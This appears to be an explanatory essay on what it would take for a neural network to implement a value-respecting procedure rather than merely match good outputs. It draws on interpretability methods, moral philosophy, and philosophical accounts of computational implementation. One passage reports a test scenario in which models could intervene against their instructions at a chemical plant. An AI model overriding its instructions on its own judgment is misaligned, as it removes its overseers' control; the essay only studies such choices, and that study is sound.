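# What it would mean for a neural network to implement a value-respecting procedure

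## Behaviour, procedure and what goes on inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process tunes until the function performs some task well. Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, produce text, including answers to moral questions such as whether someone may read a partner's messages or how flatmates should split a bill. Networks can reach the same good answer in different ways. One network might work out whether the partner agreed to have the messages read and base its answer on that. Another might object because the question contained the word "secretly", which disapproval tended to follow in the training text.

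Both networks follow a procedure, or algorithm, which is an ordered set of steps that leads from an input through intermediate results to an output. Only the first network's procedure is value-respecting, because it works out a morally relevant consideration, in this case consent, and the result then constrains the decision or counts as a factor in it. A concrete system implements an abstract procedure when it actually carries the procedure out. When does a network implement a value-respecting procedure rather than merely match its outputs, and what would someone have to find inside the network to show that it does?

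Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long asked what it would take for a brain to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces early answers to the 1960s. The question is easier to investigate in artificial networks, because researchers can record and alter every number inside them.

### Training, and the parts of a network

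Anyone who wants to know an ordinary program's procedure can read what the programmer wrote, but a network has no such text. Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a language model, the error depends on how much probability the network gave to the next word or piece of a word. After millions of repetitions the network does the job, though nobody has specified the steps. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and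 Jaburi (2025) point out how odd it is that researchers know every weight and can compute the output for any input, yet typically cannot say how the network does what it does.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes four numbers, each 0 or 1, and outputs whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The answer is yes for 1, 1, 0, 0 and no for 1, 0, 0, 0.

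A layer is a group of units that compute their values at the same stage, using the values from the stage before. In this network's first layer after the input, one unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), while two more units do the same for the last pair. A unit's activation is its value on a given input. When the first pair is (1, 0), the first two activations are 1 and 0, and when the pair is (1, 1), both are 0. Later layers compare the two pairs and produce the answer. Geiger and colleagues chose these weights so that each unit's role is easy to interpret. In trained networks, the information is usually spread across many units that overlap in what they encode.

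Researchers have several tools for looking inside a network. One is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from activations. In the small network, a probe could learn to tell from the first two units whether the first pair is equal. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the common linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, a limitation that Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Suppose someone added to the small network a unit that copied the first unit and connected to nothing further on. A probe could read the copy accurately, even though the copy would have no effect on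 the network's answers.

Researchers test whether an inner state matters by changing it. In an intervention, they set some activations to chosen values and let the rest of the network run. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the small network answers yes. If researchers replace its first two activations with 1 and 0, the values they have on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the answer changes to no. An intervention that takes its replacement values from another input is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. Ablation is a cruder kind that deletes or flattens a component. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations to push the output one way. For example, adding 1 to the first unit on every run makes the small network treat the first pair as unequal, whether or not it is.

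### What is computed, by what steps, in what material

The usual vocabulary for sorting out these questions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, neither does paying for them in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level is a way of representing the numbers and a series of steps for transforming them, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The representation limits the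 choice of steps, since a method that is easy with Arabic numerals may be impractical with Roman ones. The bottom level is the physical device. A register full of transistors may run the same algorithm as a child with a pencil, and Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two engineers built from wooden construction toys.

Marr's names for the levels can mislead. He calls the top level "computational", although it leaves out how the computation is done, and the bottom level "implementation", a word philosophers in this debate use for a relation between two levels.

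*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The top level is the best understood, because people chose the training objective, and that objective already explains some behaviour. In one experiment the paper reports, GPT-4, now an old model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A procedure that went through the letters one at a time should not do so much better at 30, so the pattern of errors is also a clue to the middle level.

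Writers disagree about what belongs to the bottom level of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it there, and they hold that researchers know essentially everything formal about this level. Ku and colleagues also include units and circuits, which researchers are still mapping. On either view, a claim that a network works out whether someone has consented and then acts on the result belongs to the middle level, and inspecting the weights does not readily show whether it is true.

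### One function, several procedures

Sorting a list shows how procedures can differ at the middle level while their behaviour at the top level is the same. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort builds up an ordered list one item at a time: 4, then 2, 4, then 2, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half, orders each half to get 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front items. Both return the same result for every list, but their intermediate results differ. On this input, only insertion sort forms the list 2, 3, 4, and only merge sort forms the ordered half 1, 3. Changing that half to 1, 5 before the final merge would make merge sort return 1, 2, 4, 5, but insertion sort has no corresponding half to change.

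In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) holds that many programs express one algorithm and many algorithms compute one function. He proposes defining an algorithm as the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same, for instance because they differ only in the order of two unrelated steps. He admits that what counts as essentially the same is partly subjective, and that different purposes may call for different answers.

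Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do it by simple carrying. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Later analyses reached different conclusions about whether different networks solve the task in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. It finds that the circuits differ but that a more abstract description fits them all. Two networks can therefore run the same procedure under a coarse description and different procedures under a fine one, so a claim about what a network implements has to specify the level of description.

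### Why a good record is not enough

Insertion sort and merge sort always give the same output, but knowing which one a machine runs helps to predict its speed and what will happen if a part breaks. For ten thousand items in the worst order for insertion sort, insertion sort makes about 50 million comparisons, while merge sort makes at most about 124,000. Knowing the procedure matters more for a trained network, because usually nobody has proved that the network is right on every input; people have only seen it do well on the inputs they tried. Two networks can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and still compute different functions.

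Some networks sort by a procedure that researchers can read from the weights. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the design behind language models, that took ten numbers between 0 and 50 and output them in order. Transformers rely on attention, a component that lets each position in a sequence draw on others to varying degrees. One set of weights directs attention to the smallest listed number that is larger than the current one, and another copies that number to the output. Given the list 8, 3, 5, the network outputs 5 after 3. This procedure is closest to selection sort, the textbook method of repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, and is neither insertion sort nor merge sort.

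Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained many such networks with two attention layers to sort lists of sixteen different whole numbers. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. The trained networks sorted lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers deleted the second attention layer, some networks sorted as well as before, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort longer lists almost perfectly, although they had never trained on any.

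The gaps between neighbouring numbers explain this. The more numbers a list draws from a fixed range, the smaller these gaps become, until every gap is 1 in a list that uses the whole range. Single-stage networks cannot sort a run of consecutive integers even when the list is short. They scored perfectly at length sixteen despite this flaw because random lists of that length almost never contain such a run. In two-stage networks, the first layer tends to deal with close neighbours and the second with distant ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also think that the first layer passes the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search.

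Two stages are not always better than one. When the same researchers trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks performed better on longer lists. We can judge which network to trust from an account of how each handles close numbers, at least for sorting, but not from the number of layers in use.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or met neither condition. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest, some networks counted, some checked nesting, and a few went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not apply to familiar strings.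 Attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which networks would check nesting. Yet when Li and colleagues flattened the attention, some of the networks with these patterns got better at the nesting rule, so the patterns had been hindering the rule in those networks even though they were a reliable sign of it.

A sign can thus support prediction without being a working part of the procedure. But Li and colleagues could learn what the signs meant because they had hundreds of comparable networks and knew the candidate rules in advance. Nobody has these advantages with a large language model and an open-ended task. Huang and colleagues found that causal role does help predict when a single language model will be right. One of their tasks asks whether a price lies between two bounds. They located the inner states that carry the intermediate results on familiar questions, then changed incidental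 details, such as dollars to lira, and checked whether those states still did so. On a standard score for ranking right answers above wrong ones, their best method beat earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on unfamiliar inputs across five tasks. Researchers had already at least partly identified the mechanisms behind these tasks. Without that knowledge, detecting such failures from the inside remains hard, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

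If the violations of consent in a test all happen secretly, and nothing else does, a network that works out whether someone consented will get the same score as one that reacts to the word "secretly". The two will give different answers about a surprise party, which people plan in secret without wronging anybody, and about a man who openly reads a diary after its owner told him not to. A tester can add those two cases, but moral questions are so open-ended that they can't add every case users will bring.

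In the sorting experiment, deleting a layer distinguished the two kinds of network. Whether such a test can establish that a network implements a particular procedure depends on what it means to implement a procedure, and philosophers disagree about that. The four main accounts are the simple mapping, causal, mechanistic and semantic accounts.

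## What counts as a value-respecting procedure

Whichever of these accounts is right, someone who claims that a network implements a value-respecting procedure must first say which procedures qualify.

### Doing right for the right reason

Moral philosophers have long distinguished people who act in accord with a value from people who act because of it. *Do Your Duty*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on Immanuel Kant, gives his example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price out of self-interest, and so acts in accord with duty but not because of it. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) quotes Kant's view that such agreement is "contingent and precarious", because a motive unconnected with morality will often lead to wrong acts as well.

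Making the motive more reliable would not solve the problem. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines a world where market forces always make the honest price the most profitable one. A grocer there who cares only about profit never cheats anyone, but his good conduct still seems accidental, because profit is not what makes a fair price right. Arpaly holds that people deserve moral praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a similar view, that the reasons that move the agent must coincide with those that justify the act.

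Arpaly argues that wanting to do the right thing is neither sufficient nor necessary for an action to have moral worth. She describes an extremist, Ron, who wants to kill a woman, Tamara, but holds back because she is Jewish. He believes that killing Jews is wrong, although he sees nothing wrong with killing people in general. Ron wants to act rightly and does, but for a morally irrelevant reason. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, by contrast, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person and acts on that perception, though he never puts it into words.

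These theories are about when people deserve praise, and a network may have no motives to assess, but they still help define a value-respecting procedure. The network's answer has to be determined by a fact that makes it right, such as Jim's being a person, rather than by an irrelevant one, such as Tamara's ethnicity. The network doesn't need a name for that fact or the ability to report it.

Fearnley adds the condition that the agent would also act for the right reasons in a range of similar circumstances. Critics of views like Arpaly's object that an act done for the right reasons can still be right by accident. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, answers them by appealing to conditional reasons. Benefit seems to be a reason of this kind, since it often justifies an act only if the act wrongs nobody. A system that acted on every benefit without checking for harm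 would respond to a real reason, but its answers would be right only when there happened to be no harm.

### Four systems that decide alike

An invented example, which does not model any real network, applies these ideas to consent. A host is thinking of showing party guests an old photograph of a friend. Three facts matter, and each is either true (1) or false (0). B is true if showing the photograph brings a benefit, such as amusing the guests. H is true if showing it harms someone, here by embarrassing the friend. C is true if the friend consents. Four systems could make the decision.

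The constraint procedure computes whether showing the photograph would wrong the friend (W). Showing it wrongs the friend if it harms them (H) without their consent (C), so W = H and not C. The procedure then acts if B and not W.

The two-licence procedure checks for two grounds for acting, benefit without harm (L1 = B and not H) and benefit with consent (L2 = B and C). It acts if L1 or L2 is true, without ever computing W.

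The lookup table stores an answer for each of the eight combinations of B, H and C, and retrieves the one it needs.

The approval predictor has the same structure as the constraint procedure, but its inner variable, R, is true when a reviewer would object. The reviewer might be one of the people whose ratings a developer uses in training. The predictor acts when B is true and R is false.

| B | H | C | W | L1 | L2 | Act? |
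|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The constraint procedure, the two-licence procedure and the lookup table agree on all eight rows and act on three of them. The first two must agree because "B and not (H and not C)" is logically equivalent to "(B and not H) or (B and C)". The approval predictor gives the same answers wherever reviewers object exactly when the act wrongs someone. But if the friend hides embarrassment well and the reviewer sees nothing wrong, R is 0 while W is 1, and the predictor shows the photograph. If a prudish reviewer objects to a harmless picture, the predictor makes the opposite error and withholds it.

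The constraint procedure is clearly value-respecting, since it works out whether the act would wrong someone and blocks the act if it would. The approval predictor is like Arpaly's grocer. Even if reviewers never made a mistake, it would decide based on their disapproval, which is not what makes it wrong to embarrass a friend who said no.

The lookup table is a harder case, because its answer does change when consent changes. When B and H are true, switching C from 0 to 1 changes the answer from no to yes. But the table has no intermediate result about consent or wrongdoing. Whoever filled it in may have worked out such a result, but the table only returns the stored answer. A complete table is practical only for tiny problems, since thirty yes-or-no facts require more than a billion entries. A language model cannot have memorised an answer to every moral question, though it may have memorised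 answers to many familiar ones.

### How much detail a moral procedure needs

The two-licence procedure is also value-respecting, because it takes harm and consent into account. However, it does not work out whether anyone would be wronged. Whether it is the same moral procedure as the constraint procedure depends on how much detail we use to describe them.

The difference would matter if a fault fixed one inner variable at 0. If W were stuck at 0, the constraint procedure would show the photograph even though it embarrasses a friend who refused, because that procedure allows anything it has not identified as wrong. If L2 were stuck at 0, the two-licence procedure would hold back an embarrassing photograph that the friend was happy to share, because it forbids anything for which it has not identified a licence.

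Yanofsky suggests that the right standard of sameness depends on the purpose. For a moral claim, then, the description should keep any difference that could matter morally and can drop the rest. It can leave out whether a system checks for harm before or after consent, but it should include whether a wrong rules an act out or only counts against it. The example is too coarse to show which. Take a procedure that acts if B is greater than H × (1 − C). When every value is 0 or 1, it gives the same answers as the table. But suppose B and H measure the size of the benefit and the harm. If the benefit is 3, the harm is 1 and the friend has refused (C = 0), this procedure shows the photograph, because 3 is greater than 1. A constraint would still forbid showing it, whatever the size of the benefit.

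Philosophers also distinguish honouring a value from promoting it. Pettit (2000) illustrates the difference with two kinds of pacifist in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, where he uses "instantiating" for what he had earlier called "honouring". One pacifist holds that people should be non-violent themselves, even if the result is more violence overall. The other wants as little violence as possible and would fight a war that really would end all wars. The two often agree in practice. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

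The same split can arise over consent. Suppose reading one person's messages without permission would stop somebody from publishing the private messages of twenty others. The constraint procedure does not read that person's messages. B is true because protecting the twenty is a benefit, but W is also true and blocks the act. A procedure that promoted respect for consent would compare one violation with twenty and read the messages. Both procedures work out who has consented, and both are value-respecting in the broad sense that consent affects the decision. Someone who says that a network "respects consent" should therefore specify which procedure the network runs.

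A procedure's structure does not reveal which moral theory its designer holds. Pettit points out that someone who wants to promote a value need not calculate the effects of every choice, because fixed routines may promote it better. A designer who cared only about the total number of violations might build the constraint procedure because estimates of distant effects are unreliable, for instance, and the network would still implement a constraint.

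According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pettit argues in a later book, *The Robust Demands of the Good*, that respect takes more than behaving well in the circumstances that happen to arise. He thinks we value a respectful person's disposition to show restraint even if the situation were different. Similarly, an honest person tells the truth even when it is inconvenient.

### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

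People who test language models make a similar point with a distinction borrowed from linguistics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. One success or failure is not enough to prove whether a capacity is present. For example, a model may fail a test because it can't produce the required answer format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability.

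Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, applied the distinction between performance and competence to morality in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

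The paper names several obstacles to testing for it, including the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A network could do both. If it had learned from its training text to work out who consented, and to decide accordingly, it would be reproducing a pattern and running a value-respecting procedure. The worrying case is a network that has learned a different pattern, such as associating the word "secretly" with disapproval.

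Another obstacle is that moral relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party. The day of the week on which the lie happens makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend changing relevant and irrelevant details of a question separately to see which affect the answer. They also recommend varying the wording and format, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

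In the photograph example, the values of B, H and C are given. A language model has to find them in a description that doesn't label them, but most tests don't require this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. Almost all of them used scenarios in which the morally relevant features had already been picked out, and only one gave models a raw stream of information.

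In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that help. They first gave six language models and a group of lay people 12 scenarios from published collections, and asked them to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and say what further information would be useful. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

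A second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant features left among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were now significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people. Models and people did not differ significantly in giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions, so the weakness appeared mainly at the start of the process, in noticing and weighing the relevant facts.

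The result fits the idea that ready-made scenarios make models look better than they are, but the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and cluttered, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also selected the best human answer to each scenario, which set a higher standard than a typical person would. Professional philosophers scored no better than lay people, which may mean that they reason no better about everyday problems or that the lay judges did not recognise better reasoning. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

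Newer work is more favourable to the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reused a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes, lists of the points that a good analysis should cover. Models had scored rather poorly when they wrote free-form answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked them to write marking schemes instead. The schemes written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 to 72% for their free-form answers. Part of the earlier shortfall therefore came from the task the models were given.

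Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86% of the points, nearly as many as the large models did, although their free-form answers scored below 60%. So even a weak model can list most of the considerations that bear on a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing these shows what a model knows, and that organising them into a sound answer is a different ability. A network could list consent among the relevant considerations and still base its decision on something else.

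Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied models' decisions rather than their analyses. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, one of which was monitoring a chemical plant with a growing leak. The model could intervene at once, against its instructions, or wait for legal review. The researchers marked neither choice as correct. They checked whether a model's choices stayed the same on repeated runs and when only the wording changed, and whether the choices moved in a consistent direction as the stakes rose. They also checked whether the model avoided options that everyone involved considered worse.

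No model met these conditions in all three jobs. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. If a rewording keeps every relevant fact but reverses the decision, something besides those facts must also affect the decision. The model may work out the relevant considerations under some wordings and not others, so the result is stronger evidence against a stable value-respecting procedure than against any such procedure.

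Passing a rewording test would be weaker evidence than failing one. The four systems in the photograph example would all pass if the reviewers judged correctly, because none of them receives any wording. Libert and colleagues present their conditions as a minimum a system must meet before anyone can align it with a particular set of values.

### Whether moral judgment can be a procedure

Some philosophers would reject this project because they doubt that any set of rules can capture good moral judgment. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the classic argument. On his account, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. It has to be more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because a kind person must also be able to tell when another person's rights matter more. Kindness therefore draws on the same sensitivity as fairness, and ultimately on a single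 ability to see what matters in each case.

McDowell finds it implausible that, for any reasonably adult moral outlook, this ability consists in knowing general principles and combining them with the facts of a case to deduce what to do. However carefully someone wrote the rules down, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, and not necessarily because the person had changed their mind. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. If so, no fixed list of considerations that always count the same way could be complete.

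McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger is no reason at all to leave, rather than a reason that the person has found to be weaker. McDowell says that the requirement has "silenced" it. The constraint procedure is a little like this, because once W is true, the size of the benefit makes no difference.

These arguments tell against the idea that a short list of principles could replace moral judgment. They do not show that moral judgment cannot be a procedure in the sense of an ordered set of steps. A trained network computes its output by a fixed series of operations, even if nobody could restate them as principles. Some of those operations might work out whether a person has consented, and others might work out how much consent matters in the case at hand. In symbols, the network could compute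 a score

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x*)*c*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*)*c*ₙ(*x*)

for a case *x*, where each *c* measures a consideration and each *w* is the importance that the consideration has in that case. The network acts if the score is above zero. A weight can fall to zero, which would be a crude version of silencing, and it can change sign, as Dancy's view requires. This learned, context-sensitive weighing is still a procedure.

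McDowell could answer that such a network would also meet cases in which its output seemed wrong. It probably would, but a network can carry out a value-respecting procedure and still make mistakes, as people of good judgment do. But the formula may rule nothing out if the weights can depend on the case in any way. Suppose *c*₁ is the number of letters in the question, *w*₁ is 1/*c*₁ when the system acts and −1/*c*₁ when it does not, and every other weight is zero. The formula then fits every decision the system makes, and makes the letter count look like its only moral consideration. Someone who claims that a network weighs consent must therefore find consent and its weight in the network's own workings, not just fit a formula to its answers afterwards.

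McDowell's second challenge comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fitted the rule "add 2" but did not guarantee the next step. McDowell concludes that we should distrust the picture of understanding as a hidden mechanism inferred from behaviour. Researchers can inspect a network's mechanism instead of inferring it, but they still have to decide which rule it follows.

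### What disagreement about values changes

People disagree about which considerations are morally relevant and how much they matter. Some hold that consent never justifies a serious injury. For such injuries they would replace "W = H and not C" with "W = H", which changes the answer on the last row of the table from yes to no. Others would accept the constraint in ordinary cases but abandon it to protect the twenty people whose private messages are at risk.

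Such disagreement undermines a common way of testing models. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed compared models' judgments with a reference answer, such as the majority verdict in a survey. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct verdict for a model to match. A model may then miss the reference answer only because it runs a different moral procedure, or match it only by predicting what most people say.

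This problem affects the question of implementation less. A supporter and an opponent of the constraint procedure can agree that a particular network runs it, as two people can agree about what a law requires while disagreeing about whether it is just. They only need to state the procedure precisely enough to distinguish it from competing procedures.

Calling the procedure value-respecting requires a moral judgment. Ron's reasoning has the same form as the constraint procedure, since he works out a fact about Tamara and lets it rule out killing her. We need a view about what matters morally to say that her ethnicity is the wrong fact. Even the idea of acting for the right reasons may not be neutral between moral theories. Markovits argues for her account without assuming any particular theory of right and wrong, but she finds that it has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism,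 and she treats this as an objection to utilitarianism. Someone who claims that a network implements a value-respecting procedure is therefore making a factual claim about the network and a moral claim about the procedure, and evidence from inside the network can support only the factual claim.

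## The simple mapping account and the argument that everything computes everything

The factual claim is easiest to establish on the simple mapping account, the most permissive of the four. It goes back to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* states it, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if it meets two conditions:

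1. There is a mapping from the physical states of S to the states of C.
2. Whenever C has a step from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂, then if S is in a physical state that maps to *s*₁, it goes on to one that maps to *s*₂.

A mapping usually groups many physical states together, because a physical system has far more states than a program does. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives the example of a computer chip. Engineers treat every voltage close to 0 volts as low and every voltage close to 2 or 3 volts as high, and by convention label these 0 and 1. The account makes sense of Marr's remark that a cash register and a child with a pencil may run the same algorithm, since both go through states that map to the same steps.

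The trouble comes from the "if" in the second condition. It is the weakest conditional in logic, false only when S is in a state that maps to *s*₁ and then fails to go on to one that maps to *s*₂, so it leaves open what S would do in circumstances that never arise. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 map to 0 and the other two temperatures map to 1, the rock implements a device that alternates between 0 and 1, even though the same rock at temperature T in the evening might cool instead.

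### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. Putnam starts with automata that receive no input.

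Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let *s*₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. The rock goes through these sets in order, and they do not overlap because no total state recurs.

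An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, runs ABABABA in seven steps. We can define a physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and a physical state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", then map *a* to A and *b* to B. From 12:00 to 12:07 the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, so it meets both conditions and implements the automaton. The same method works just as easily for a different automaton. For example, the rock runs ABCABCA in the same seven minutes if *s*₁, *s*₄ and *s*₇ map to A, *s*₂ and *s*₅ to B, and *s*₃ and *s*₆ to C.

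In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He says it is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He is more worried that physics alone doesn't make a state a 0 or a 1, because that depends on an observer treating it that way.

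Arguments like these are called triviality arguments, because they would make it trivial to say that a system implements a procedure. Curtis-Trudel shows that a mapping exists whenever an object has at least as many states as the computation, whatever the object is made of and however its parts interact. He adds that we would lose explanations and predictions. For example, we might explain why a laptop slows down so much on long lists by saying it runs selection sort rather than merge sort. On the simple mapping account the laptop runs merge sort too, so that explanation fails. Knowing that a robot runs a particular route-finding procedure would not help anyone predict its route, because it would be running all the other procedures as well, and some procedure would be sure to fit whatever route it took.

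An obvious objection is that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" is not a natural state of a rock, but Chalmers does not rely on it because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Copeland rejects Putnam's mappings for a different reason, which is that they are constructed after the event. Whoever makes the mapping already has the sequence ABABABA and divides the rock's history to fit it, so the rock contributes nothing to working out the sequence.

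### A clock and a dial

Chalmers thinks Putnam went wrong by considering only what the rock happened to do. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone from *a* into some state that is neither *a* nor *b*. A system that implements the automaton has to move from *a* to *b* reliably, including under other conditions.

His second objection concerns states that the automaton has but does not visit. Suppose the alternating automaton also has states C and D, which lead to each other. If it starts in A, it never reaches them, so Putnam's mapping assigns no part of the rock's history to C or D. But a system that implements the whole automaton must be one that would go on to D if it were in C. Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the list of states the automaton goes through on one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

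Both objections add requirements to the simple mapping account. But Chalmers shows that an object can meet these requirements with only a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays in whatever position someone puts it in. Most physical systems contain a dial, and Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock would do.

In the state [*i*, *j*], the clock is at *i* and the dial is at *j*. With the dial at 1, the system goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, which map to A, B, A and so on. The clock keeps going in any weather, which answers the first objection. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on, which map to C, D, C and so on. This answers the second objection. The recipe works for every automaton without input, as long as the dial has enough positions and the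 clock does not run out.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the automaton goes through a single sequence of states until it starts to repeat. These automata are also too simple to describe the decision about the photograph, in which the next step depends on whether the friend consents.

### An input memory and a prime tester

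Putnam accepts that a rock does not implement automata with inputs and outputs, because it does not give the right outputs. For these automata, he makes the weaker claim that a system that gives the right outputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Many automata share any given behaviour, and their internal organisation may differ greatly. If Putnam is right, a system has a certain internal organisation whenever it behaves as if it did.

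Chalmers again objects that Putnam's mapping covers only the inputs that actually arrive. Adding a clock and a dial does not fix this, because one physical state may result from two different combinations of earlier state and input, and the automaton may need to be in different states in the two cases. The system therefore also needs an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a written list of the inputs would. For each sequence, we work out on paper which state the automaton would reach, and map the matching memory state to it. The dial covers any automaton states that no sequence reaches. The transitions now hold for every input that might have arrived, so any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same behaviour as the system.

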